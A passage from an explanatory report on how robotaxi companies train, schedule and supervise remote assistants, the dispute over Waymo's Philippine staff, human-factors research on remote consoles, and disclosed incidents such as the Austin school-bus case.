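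Waymo also tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition. These tests are closer to the task, since an assistant has to read coloured signals and judge where a path runs through a camera image. May Mobility looks for experience in remote operations and prefers applicants with a degree in a relevant field.

Motional is the only company that gave a length for its training, about 60 days. Its trainees go from the classroom to a closed course and then work with an instructor beside them. May Mobility's trainees start with simulations and a certification test, then do supervised work with live vehicles, first away from public roads and then on them. Tesla's operators, who may have to drive, also train behind the wheel.

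Waymo plays back recordings of real events in its simulations and requires assistants to recertify every six months. Regular recertification suits a service whose software changes often, because an assistant's knowledge of what the car can do soon becomes outdated. Zoox retrains its tacticians when it changes their tools or expands its service area. The letters describe what trainees study, but none gives a pass rate, so it is unclear how well trainees perform by the end.

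### Shifts and sobriety

Aurora's shifts are the longest, at 12 hours. Its specialists work days or nights to support trucks around the clock, with four shifts one week and three the next, for an average of 42 hours a week. Waymo's example shifts last nine hours, including one from 9 pm to 6 am. Its assistants can log out when they are tired, and the system then sends their tasks to someone else.

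May Mobility sets the most specific rules for rest. Assistants take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work and a half-hour lunch, which leaves 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work. Tesla's operators get two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch, and can't work more than five days in a row. May Mobility and Waymo keep personal phones away from the desks, while Aurora limits their use.

Tesla and Waymo both test staff for drugs and alcohol at random. Waymo tests 45% of its assistants every three months. If each selection is independent, an assistant has about a 9% chance (0.55⁴) of avoiding every test in a year. Nuro tests regularly, under a program modeled on federal transport rules. Aurora tests applicants, and tests employees when their manager has reasonable grounds for suspicion.

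Motional may order a test when an employee shows signs of impairment. Zoox screens applicants for drugs and dismisses tacticians who break its rules on drugs or alcohol. May Mobility's letter mentions no drug tests for its assistants. Before each shift, the assistants answer questions about rest and sobriety, and a manager judges whether they are fit to work. The manager may notice obvious drunkenness or exhaustion but is less likely to detect milder impairment.

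### How companies handle mistakes

All seven companies keep records of remote sessions. Tesla audits a selection every week. If a reviewer finds a gap in an operator's knowledge, Tesla removes the operator from active work for coaching. May Mobility searches its records for sessions that staff could have handled better, builds a simulation of each one and discusses it with the assistant involved. It dismisses assistants whose mistakes are severe or continue after repeated correction.

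Waymo withdraws an assistant's certificate immediately after a mistake and requires more training before they return. This protects the cars if the assistant misunderstood a rule. But if a confusing screen caused the error, the next assistant may make it too. Aurora's approach suits that problem better, because Aurora investigates how an error arose and may change the tool or procedure. Waymo may do the same, though its letter concentrates on the individual.

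Waymo's performance measures include correctness and handling time, and Motional's include successful completion and the time taken to connect and resolve a request. Speed matters when a car is blocking a lane, but it can also encourage an assistant to approve a plan before looking at the whole scene, so correctness matters more than time as a measure. No company gave its error rate in its letter.

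### What the auditors checked at Waymo

Waymo commissioned the German testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance programme in 2025. In a blog post, Waymo (2025) said that the auditors reviewed training, working practices and cybersecurity, and watched operations first-hand for several days. They also considered whether the staff's activities counted as remote assistance or remote driving. Waymo reported that its policies and practices conformed to the AVSC's 2023 best practice.

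The audit is better evidence than a company's description of itself, since outsiders watched the work. But Waymo's post gives only the conclusion, without the number of sessions the auditors examined, any mistakes they found or any changes they recommended. The post also doesn't name the centre they visited, so readers can't tell whether the Philippine sites work to the same standard as the American ones. The AVSC published its guidance on training and human factors in August 2026, too late for the auditors to use.

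An audit also describes a programme at only one point in time. Philip Koopman complained in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* that Waymo lacked "ongoing independent oversight" of whether its daily practice matched its claims. His point is strong because Waymo's staffing and software have continued to change since the audit.

### The dispute over staff in the Philippines

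Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo later said about half do. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants abroad. Senator Markey called the practice "completely unacceptable". Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, asked the Transportation Department to investigate it, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

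Some of the public reaction came from a misunderstanding. The technology site TechSpot reported in Sims' *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that Waymo's cars switch control to remote drivers, then corrected the article. Miller argued that remote assistance was neither new nor shameful, since Waymo had described it publicly in 2024. He still thought the workers' location mattered, because work across borders makes accountability and oversight harder.

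Markey's first objection is delay. Waymo says messages take a median of about 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an overseas centre, compared with 150 for an American one. The company argues that the route through the network matters more than distance, and notes that its centres in Arizona and Michigan have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that the overseas delay is still two-thirds longer.

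The extra 100 milliseconds of latency matters little when the assistant is only giving advice. A car at 25 mph travels about a metre in that time, but the assistant takes seconds to look at the scene and answer, and the ADS has to allow for those seconds wherever the assistant sits. Markey's office cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that no research had identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

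His objection about licences is harder to dismiss. Waymo's overseas assistants hold Philippine licences, which do not require knowledge of American traffic rules. If an assistant misreads a sign or signal, the onboard checks may not catch the mistake. Waymo responds that it trains the assistants on local road rules and requires upper-intermediate English (level B2).

An American licence would not fully solve the problem either. Someone who passed a driving test in Michigan may advise a car in San Francisco without having taken California's test. A test on the rules of each city an assistant serves would be more useful than a licence from any one place. Waymo's letter does not specify how the company tests its assistants' knowledge of local rules.

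Companies that keep the work in the United States also cite the need to communicate with police and fire services. Bot Auto, a driverless truck company in Houston, promised to use only U.S.-based assistants because they would know emergency procedures and speak fluent English, according to The Trucker's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*. This argument is weaker against Waymo, whose U.S.-based Event Response Team talks to the police and fire services.

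Critics also raise security concerns, though they and the companies often discuss different risks. In Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026), Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's robotics centre, worried about remote workers abroad viewing live footage of Washington. Waymo's spokesman replied that the car controls itself and can refuse unsafe guidance, which addresses the risk of someone misdirecting a car but not her concern about who sees the footage. The encryption, managed computers and ban on personal devices that Waymo described to Markey are more relevant, though they cannot stop an authorised assistant from remembering what is on the screen.

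Markey's office added that foreign laws might apply to the data instead of American protections. Using vendors also makes responsibility less clear, because an American regulator would have to deal with a contractor in another jurisdiction as well as Waymo.

The last objection concerns jobs. NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines* reported that Markey, at the hearing, distinguished Uber and Lyft replacing taxis from jobs that "go completely overseas". The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino 'response agents' for help* (2026) reported that he also criticised the reliance on lower-paid labour. Waymo says that using both local and international centres lets it operate around the clock as it expands, and that it creates many more American jobs in depots, maintenance and construction. It has not published what its local or international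 assistants earn. Waymo was still using the Philippine centres in August 2026, according to Colorado Politics.

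## How well can a person judge a street scene from a remote console?

A remote assistant, whether in Michigan or the Philippines, starts each request knowing less about the scene than a driver on the spot would. In experiments, people have still answered simple requests in about a minute or less, but the experiments did not measure how often people approve plans they should have rejected.

### What the assistant misses

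A driver who comes upon a blocked lane has already been on that street for some time and may have passed a roadworks sign, heard a siren or watched a van pull up, but a remote assistant sees only the blocked lane. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) quote an experienced operator who compared opening a session to landing "from nowhere".

The assistant now has to build what psychologists call situation awareness. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard model with three levels: perceiving what is in the scene, understanding what it means for the task, and predicting what will happen next. If a van blocks the lane, the assistant can perceive it from one image. To understand whether the van is parked or only pausing, the assistant needs to know how long it has stood there. To predict whether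 it will pull out, the assistant may need to have seen the driver climb back in. Missing the seconds before the request therefore harms understanding and prediction the most.

The video equipment also limits what a person can judge. Schrank and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which people who watched a scene by video did poorly at finding their bearings and identifying objects. Video has improved a great deal since then, so the effect may be smaller now, but depth and slope are still hard to judge from a flat image.

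A remote assistant can't look over their shoulder. Six of Tener and Lanir's 14 participants asked for an all-round view, particularly to the rear, and five wanted cameras they could point themselves. Extra screens only partly solve this problem, because an operator may not notice what they show. Three participants found the live video so absorbing that they thought an operator might miss a warning at the edge of the display. Eye tracking in *Introducing ROADS* supports their concern, since participants in that study hardly looked at the panel that listed waiting cars.

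Sound is easier to restore, and an audio feed like Zoox's may reveal an ambulance before it comes into view.

### How long simple requests take

Schrank and colleagues, mostly at the German Aerospace Center, tested remote assistance with 34 young engineers. German law requires a technical qualification for the equivalent job. The participants sat before seven screens and helped simulated shuttles with three tasks. In the first, a shuttle had stopped at a puddle that reflected nearby buildings, and the participant approved its plan to continue. In the second, the participant set waypoints through the oncoming lane to get around a parked vehicle. In the third, the participant picked a new route to avoid a closed road.

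The researchers added a memory task to some trials to imitate the other demands of a busy shift. Participants heard a digit every five seconds and compared it with the previous one or, in the harder version, with the one before that. The table shows the average time in seconds from accepting a request to resolving it.

| Task | No memory task | Easier memory task | Harder memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
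| Approve the plan at the puddle | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| Set waypoints | 51 | 47 | 54 |
| Choose a route | 46 | 45 | 54 |

Participants also took six to eight seconds to accept a request, whatever else they were doing.

Oddly, participants were fastest with the easier memory task, probably because of practice, since everyone completed the trials without a memory task first. The researchers varied the order of the two memory tasks, so comparing those two columns is fairer. Participants took about seven seconds longer with the harder task than with the easier one. The harder task also lowered their ratings of their own situation awareness, from 7.6 with no memory task to 6.0, on a scale from −5 to 13.

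Schrank and colleagues recommend that someone other than the remote assistant take passenger calls, so that the assistant can concentrate on the vehicle. Tesla's remote staff do both jobs, though Tesla did not tell Markey whether one person ever has to do both at once.

One weakness of the awareness ratings is that someone who has confidently misread a scene may still give a high score. The puddle task is also limited, because the console suggested continuing and that was the right answer. No trial had water that was too deep, so the experiment measured how quickly people agree with a sound plan, not whether they would notice a bad one.

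### Choosing a path and drawing one

*Introducing ROADS* gave people more to decide. Its 23 participants, who had no experience of remote control, guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks. They chose among paths the software offered, clicked waypoints, or drew a path with the mouse. One to four cars requested help at once, and the participant had two minutes to help them all. Each participant handled 30 requests.

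| Method | Workload (out of 20, lower is better) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an offered path | 6.1 | 82 |
| Clicking waypoints | 8.0 | 65 |
| Drawing a path | 9.7 | 58 |

Participants missed the most requests when they had to draw, and the gap between drawing and the other two methods widened sharply with four cars. Average workload across the three methods rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four.

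The cars also kept closer to the middle of their lanes when participants chose an offered path. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because the software generated those paths to suit the lanes. A participant could pick one without much thought and the car would still stay near the middle of its lane.

One participant in the study suggested adding an option to reverse the car, even though that option had been available throughout, which is a concern for console design.

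### What experienced operators thought

Twelve of Tener and Lanir's 14 participants had operated unmanned ground vehicles, many of them in the army, and the other two had helped develop remote operation systems. The participants clicked through a prototype of 175 screens and gave commands such as "Bypass from Left" in scenarios with a police roadblock, a busy junction and an obstacle in the road.

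Thirteen of the 14 thought that guiding a car by commands was realistic, but four would have preferred a steering wheel and pedals at the busy junction. One of them said she would want to change the car's movement immediately if a motorcycle entered the junction. She also objected to plotting a path because it creates "something static in a dynamic world". Her objection is weaker if the car can stop or wait on its own.

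Participants rated information quality at 3.5 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), slightly worse than the usual 3.0 for such tests. No one handled live traffic, so the ratings are opinions about a design and don't measure how well people used it.

None of these three studies tested remote driving with a wheel and pedals. The closest is the path drawing in *Introducing ROADS*, which some researchers class as remote driving. The specialists whom Brecht and colleagues consulted compared both kinds of help, but without operating either. Of six methods, they ranked correcting the car's perception as the least mentally demanding but the worst for controllability, meaning the operator's ability to recognise a critical situation and act on it. They ranked direct remote driving the opposite way on both measures. Operators may therefore find it easy to approve something but hard to recover if the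 approval was wrong.

### Agreeing too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Plan approval seems likely to encourage this bias, because most proposals are presumably sound and agreeing takes one click.

Ordinary performance figures can hide the problem. Suppose a car's software makes 1,000 proposals and 20 of them are bad. An assistant who approves everything is right 98% of the time. A more careful assistant who catches 15 of the bad proposals but also rejects 30 good ones is right only 96.5% of the time, and would be slower.

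Waymo did not explain in its letter to Markey how it scores assistants' answers. If it counted every answer equally, the careless assistant would score better on both of Waymo's measures, correctness and handling time. A more useful measure would be the share of bad proposals that an assistant rejects. Bad proposals are probably rare, so a company would have to plant some in simulations to measure this reliably. Waymo could use its existing training simulations.

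People don't accept everything a console offers. Four of Tener and Lanir's participants were reluctant to use a suggested U-turn at the busy junction because it would not get the car into the traffic it needed to join. But they were experienced operators, and researchers prompted them to be critical by asking for their opinions. An assistant near the end of a night shift doesn't get that prompt.

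The onboard check may make the bias worse. An assistant who believes the car will reject any unsafe plan has less reason to look hard at it. If engineers also count on the assistant to catch errors in the software's interpretation of the scene, each is relying on the other for a check that may not happen.

### How a question can steer the answer

If a police officer is standing in a junction with one arm raised, the car could ask the remote assistant "Is the officer waving me through?" or "What is the officer signalling?" The first question mentions only one possibility, so the assistant may look for signs of that one. A yes-or-no question also doesn't let the assistant answer that a lorry is hiding the officer's hand.

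According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

Screen layout can influence people's decisions, just as wording can. Schrank and colleagues' console displayed a recommended action, such as "Give Clearance", with the details of the request. Tener and Lanir's console put some commands under "Suggested" and the rest under "More Commands", which one participant praised. Such layouts save time when the recommendation is right but make the better choice harder to find when it is wrong.

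It can also be unclear to remote assistants how the car will carry out a command. Five participants in Tener and Lanir's study wanted the command "Progress Slowly" refined, and one didn't know whether the car would creep forward and stop or travel a set distance. An assistant could therefore approve a command that moves the car in a way they didn't intend.

### Time pressure

German law does not allow a remote assistant's help to be time-critical, according to Schrank and colleagues. The assistant may still feel hurried, because a passenger is sitting in the car and traffic may be building up behind it.

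Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the assistant's review. Schrank and colleagues' participants took about 40 seconds to approve the puddle request after it appeared. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Waymo's staff are trained specialists, some of their requests are much simpler than the puddle, and the length of the simulated scenes affected the laboratory times. Even so, a few seconds leave little time to rewind the video or check a second camera. An average for path suggestions alone would be more informative, but Waymo has not published one.

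### Fatigue and long waits

Too little work can be as harmful as too much. Schrank and colleagues give the example of Bad Aibling in Bavaria, where a rail controller had been playing a game on his phone and two trains collided on a single track, killing twelve people. A robotaxi assistant is less able to cause a disaster, but may have similar stretches with nothing to do.

Beyond limits on shifts and phone use, Aurora tells its specialists to leave their workstations during breaks and lets them report fatigue without punishment. Tesla says its software detects inattention but doesn't say how. Waymo relies partly on keeping interactions short.

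The experiments don't help much in judging these measures. In Schrank and colleagues' trials with a memory task, participants waited 25 seconds for a request to appear, and their whole visit lasted about two and a half hours. Sessions in *Introducing ROADS* averaged 80 minutes. Neither study reproduced the conditions of a request that arrives at four in the morning after a long quiet spell. Tener and Lanir suggest that a control centre could track operators' vigilance through physiological measurements and take it into account when assigning requests. This might catch tiredness that an operator fails to notice or admit, but it would mean monitoring employees' bodies throughout a shift.

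### What the latency figures mean

Latency is the time a message takes to travel between the car and the assistant, excluding the assistant's thinking time. The table gives the one-way latencies that companies reported to Markey's inquiry and how far a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second would travel in that time.

| Connection | One-way latency | Cyclist's movement |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres (median) | 150 ms | 0.75 m |
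| Waymo, Philippine centres (median) | 250 ms | 1.25 m |
| May Mobility, usual range | 100–140 ms | 0.5–0.7 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 2.5 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 1 m |
| Motional, car to assistant | 300 ms | 1.5 m |
| Motional, assistant to car | 80 ms | 0.4 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 1.7 m |

Half of Waymo's messages take longer than the medians it reported, and its letter gives no worst case. Aurora and Tesla provided no figures. The omission matters more for Tesla because its staff may drive a car remotely.

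The 300-millisecond figure that Markey's office cites for remote driving comes from 2019 work on teleoperation by Neumeier and colleagues. Remote driving depends on continuous monitoring, which *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) treats as mandatory. With a delay, the driver reacts to where the car was, and the correction arrives later still, so the driver may steer too far and have to correct again. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

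A single message of advice doesn't need such a stream of corrections. If a car has stopped behind a fallen branch, an extra 300 milliseconds of delay only makes it leave slightly later. The specialists in Brecht and colleagues' study accordingly ranked all three methods of remote assistance above all three methods of remote driving for coping with an unstable network.

A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 50 metres during a 10-second review and 1.25 metres during a 250-millisecond transmission. If messages take 250 milliseconds in each direction, a full exchange with a Philippine centre lasts 10.5 seconds, and the cyclist covers 52.5 metres. An exchange with an American centre lasts 10.3 seconds, so moving the work to the United States would reduce that distance by one metre, to 51.5 metres.

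The video keeps updating during the review, so an assistant who keeps watching will see the cyclist approach. But one who decides at first glance and then spends several seconds operating the console may be acting on what the street looked like before those seconds passed.

A delayed image matters most when the assistant is judging something that changes quickly and that the ADS can't interpret for itself. If a police officer switches from "go" to "stop", an image delayed by half a second may still show "go" when the assistant clicks. The onboard check may then find the road empty and let the car proceed. The problem is worse if the car is already moving. At 25 mph it covers about 110 metres in 10 seconds, so it may have passed the officer before the answer arrives.

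Waymo tells its staff to escalate the problem if latency becomes significant, but that doesn't help when the connection is good and the assistant's answer has become outdated.

### What could reduce mistakes

Neutral wording is the easiest remedy. The console could display the question "What is the officer signalling?" with the options "go", "stop" and "cannot tell", none of them highlighted. The confusion over "Progress Slowly" is indirect evidence that wording deserves testing, but Tener and Lanir did not compare alternative phrases. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same scenes with leading and neutral questions and counting the wrong answers. They should also record response times, because neutral questions may take longer to answer.

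A second reviewer could catch some mistakes, at roughly twice the staff time. If each of two people misses one bad plan in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. In practice they won't be fully independent, because glare or a leading question can mislead both people. The second reviewer should at least not see the first answer. None of the three experiments tested a second reviewer. Motional's staff can escalate a request to on-site supervisors, but this helps only if the first assistant realises something is doubtful. Companies could reserve double review for stopped cars and for questions whose answers the onboard check can't test.

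An approval could also expire. May Mobility says its system prevents vehicles from carrying out "expired" commands, but it gives no time limit and lists this as a cybersecurity measure, which may be meant to stop an attacker from resending an old message. A fixed time limit for human judgement is hard to choose. Ten seconds is harmless for a fallen branch but far too long for an officer's signal, and a very short limit would produce repeated requests. It would make more sense for the approval to lapse when something relevant changes, such as the officer moving, but the car would have to detect the change, even if it didn't understand it.

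Replaying the seconds before a request is the most direct way to supply the missing context. Waymo's console already lets assistants rewind the video. There is little evidence that this improves their answers, though participants in Tener and Lanir's study liked a related feature that displayed traffic signs for context. Watching ten seconds of video at double speed takes the assistant five seconds, during which the cyclist rides another 25 metres, so the live video would have to stay visible beside the replay.

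Schrank and colleagues' puddle scenario would make a good test. Researchers could vary the depth of the water, show half the participants a replay of another car driving through it, and count how many people in each group approve the crossing when the water is too deep.

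## What went wrong in the disclosed incidents?

At least two wrong answers from remote assistants are on the public record. Waymo admitted that its staff gave a van wrong guidance among traffic cones in Chandler, Arizona, in 2021. In March 2026, federal investigators reported that an assistant had given a car in Austin the wrong answer about a school bus. A remote assistant's mistake probably also sent a Waymo car through a red light in San Francisco in 2024, though the evidence is weaker. Nobody reported an injury in any of these cases.

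### Traffic cones in Chandler

In the spring of 2021, Joel Johnson, who films his Waymo rides, was in a driverless van that needed to turn right. Cones blocked the lane it was trying to enter, according to his account in Fox 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo taxi gets stuck in Chandler traffic, runs from support crew*. The van stopped and sent a request for help.

A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes what happened next. An employee told Johnson through the van's speakers when a roadside crew would arrive. A few minutes later the van moved into the open left lane, then shifted again and blocked the whole road. Construction workers removed the cones, but the van stood still for several minutes with a clear route ahead. It drove off just as the crew arrived, met more cones, stopped, and drove off again when the crew came near. A crew member eventually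 got into the driver's seat and finished the trip.

Waymo said in a statement printed by Autoblog (2021) that the van had detected an unusual situation and asked a remote specialist for more information. The remote team then "provided incorrect guidance", which made it hard for the van to get back on its route. Waymo did not say what the guidance was. The team may have marked the wrong lane as closed or suggested a poor path, and it's unclear which of the van's odd movements the mistake caused.

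Two outside observers were more troubled by what happened after the wrong guidance. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving at the University of South Carolina, was surprised that nobody had ordered the van to stay put so the crew could take over. In Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*, he blamed poor coordination between the van, the remote staff and the people on the ground. Brad Templeton, who writes about robotaxis, argued in 4brad's *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation* that remote operators will occasionally give wrong instructions and that the real failure was the inability to recover from one.

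They seem to be right. The guidance left a van stuck in the road, which is a nuisance, but a van that pulls away as people approach could hurt someone. A command to hold still would have removed that danger, regardless of the assistant's earlier mistakes.

### A red light in San Francisco

In January 2024, a Waymo car stopped at a red light at a San Francisco junction, then set off while the light was still red. It detected a moped coming from the side and braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car, which was stationary by then. The car did not touch the rider or the moped.

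These facts come from the crash report that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) reproduces it. In the report's narrative, Waymo neither explains why the car moved on red nor mentions remote staff.

The suggestion of a remote mistake comes from Templeton, who wrote on 4brad in March 2024 that a "serious Waymo incident" had turned out to be a human remote assistance operator's error. His post does not name the incident, but he probably meant the moped case, since the date and seriousness both fit.

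Waymo filed its report only because a passenger in the car said the moped might have been damaged. If the moped rider had kept his balance, the car would still have run a red light, but Waymo might not have filed a crash report.

### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented case took place on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

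At about 7:55 am, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

A Waymo car with nobody inside was heading east in the left through-lane. It was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

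The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before anyone answered, a fourth car passed the bus, this time in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none hit anyone.

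Because the assistant worked in Michigan, neither a foreign driving licence nor the longer connection to the Philippines can explain the mistake.

It is less clear why the robotaxi sent the question. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Star, attributes the question to other vehicles passing the bus. The NTSB says only that the question came after those vehicles passed. If the Reuters explanation is correct, three drivers who broke the law may have made the software less certain about a bus it had already stopped for. The same traffic could have influenced the assistant, since cars passing a bus suggest that its signals are off.

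### Why the onboard check let the car go

The most likely explanation is that the path passed the onboard check. The checks in published designs test whether a path is clear and whether the car can physically follow it. The bus was on the far side of the road, and the Waymo car only had to continue straight along its own lane, so its path would have passed both tests.

A traffic rule should have kept the car stopped, but that rule applies only when the vehicle ahead is a school bus with its signals active. The car's question covered exactly those conditions. If the software recorded the "No" as a fact, it would have stopped applying the rule, and a planner that obeyed every rule it treated as applicable would still have driven on.

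The ADS can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, but in Austin the request was for help interpreting that sensor data. Either the ADS had no independent interpretation to check the answer against, or it had one and gave the answer more weight.

An earlier defect in Waymo's software supports this explanation. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for school buses and then set off too soon. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said the ADS had determined that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and had moved to clear the way. Waymo's account does not involve remote staff. Waymo added that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions "remained fully functional" as the cars drove past. This is somewhat reassuring, as Waymo intended, but it also means that a car can still detect children while breaking the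 rule meant to protect them.

Waymo had updated all the affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks before the Oltorf Street case. The update stops the ADS from prioritizing traffic flow over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out. It would not help a car whose software has accepted that there is no such bus.

The San Francisco case follows the same pattern, if a remote mistake did cause it. The car moved off on a red light and then braked for the moped, a hazard its collision avoidance could handle.

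In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Philip Koopman imagines a streetcar on a fixed guideway, whose driver decides only whether to stop or go at a junction. The driver mistakenly thinks the light has turned green, accelerates and hits someone crossing. Misreading one fact is enough to cause the crash, even though the driver never steers. The assistant in Novi had no pedals, and the car could still have braked for a child in its path, but the assistant's answer seems to have made the car go rather than wait, as pressing an accelerator would.

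Waymo's cars also check other facts with staff. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco, the cars asked staff for a "confirmation check", a company term that Smith quotes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. A collision test would have just as much trouble catching a mistaken confirmation at a dark junction.

### How much weight should an answer get?

An ADS does not have to treat an answer as settled. It could treat it as evidence and combine it with its own estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software gives a 70% probability that the bus's signals are active, and that assistants answer this question correctly 98% of the time, whichever answer is true. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the probability that the signals are active after a "No":

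(0.70 × 0.02) / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5%

If the software had started with a probability of 99%, the same "No" would lower it to about 67%, and the car should clearly stay where it is.

Whether 4.5% is low enough for the car to go depends on how bad each mistake would be. Waiting unnecessarily wastes a few seconds, while passing a bus that is loading children could kill one of them. If engineers treat passing the bus as 1,000 times worse than waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when the probability is below about 0.1%. A single "No" would then not be enough, and the car should wait or ask someone else.

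This design needs an accurate figure for how often assistants are wrong about buses. It also needs accurate estimates of the software's uncertainty, which are difficult to produce in unusual scenes. A simpler safeguard would be to keep checking the assistant's answer against what the cameras detect as the car moves. The stop arms were still out when the car reached the bus, so its cameras had a closer view of them than when it requested help. Stopping again on detecting an extended arm would have limited the effect of the wrong answer, though the car might have stopped awkwardly partway past the bus.

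### Waymo's account and what is still unknown

Waymo (2024) wrote that its ADS "evaluates the input" from remote staff and "independently remains in control of driving". Both statements could be true of the Austin case, since the car steered itself, could have braked, and may have evaluated the answer in some way before it moved. But Waymo did not explain what evaluation means when the input is one word about what something is.

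In January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company's overall record on school buses, saying it was confident that its cars perform better around them than human drivers do (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). He spoke before the NTSB published the exchange between the car and the assistant, so his statement doesn't explain why the assistant said "No".

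The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Its preliminary account omits how confident the software was before it requested help, which greatly affects how serious the failure was. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars sometimes request more context even when they can proceed with confidence. If the software was unsure about the bus, the assistant failed to resolve that uncertainty correctly. If it was nearly certain and requested help only as a precaution, a step meant to add safety replaced a correct decision with a wrong one.

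The "No" is also ambiguous because the car's prompt covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. The assistant could have failed to recognise the bus, thought its lights were off or clicked the wrong button. Separate questions would have shown which it was, and an assistant who had just confirmed a school bus might have looked harder at its lights. The NTSB has not said how long the assistant looked, which camera views were open, or whether the console offered a way to answer "cannot tell".

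The car might also have gone whatever remote staff replied. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the November update. One passed a bus on a special-needs route on 14 January, and another passed a bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Neither account mentions remote staff, so a software fault may have remained, and it could have affected the car on 12 January too. The timing is evidence against this, because the car waited while four other vehicles passed and moved only after the reply. The NTSB can probably find out by replaying the car's recorded data with the opposite reply, if Waymo's software allows it.

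### When remote staff came in after a collision

Eleven days after the Oltorf Street case, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and hurried into the road between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in the opposite direction. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

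The NTSB describes no remote involvement before the impact, and there was probably too little time for any. At Waymo's median delay for its American centres, a message to the assistant and a reply take 300 milliseconds. A car at 17 mph travels 2.3 metres in that time, and it would travel another 7.6 metres if the assistant took one second to notice the girl and react.

After the crash, a remote assistant, again in Novi, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb north of the site, where it waited for the police.

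Moving a car after a collision can be more dangerous than the collision itself. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over towards the side of the road with her underneath it. Its software, not a remote assistant, selected that manoeuvre and began it almost at once, so Cruise's remote staff had hardly any time to object, whatever they could see.

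In Santa Monica, the car stopped in its lane and moved to the kerb later, with human involvement. This order is better because an assistant who can see that the injured person is clear of the car can supply a fact the software may have missed, as Cruise's did. The assistant still needs a good view of the ground around the wheels.

### The ambulance in Austin

In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video of the car, which had come to pick up a passenger and stopped sideways across the road, in front of the ambulance, while trying to make a U-turn.

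A police officer appeared about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the side of the car to reach Waymo's staff. He was able to get in about 30 seconds later. While talking to Waymo, he took nearly another minute to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and the police said the delay had no serious consequences.

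Axios does not report that the car sent remote staff a question or that they gave it advice, so there is no wrong answer to examine here. The remote staff helped someone else take over, but this was slow for an emergency and required an officer who was free to deal with a stuck taxi during a shooting. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported a similar worry from Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin school district's police, who said the last thing he would want during an incident at a school was a driverless car in the way of first responders.

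A remote driver might have cleared the road sooner, which is Tesla's argument for allowing direct control. But that driver would have had to rely on cameras to reverse or turn the car among frightened people, with an ambulance close behind.

### When the remote operator was driving

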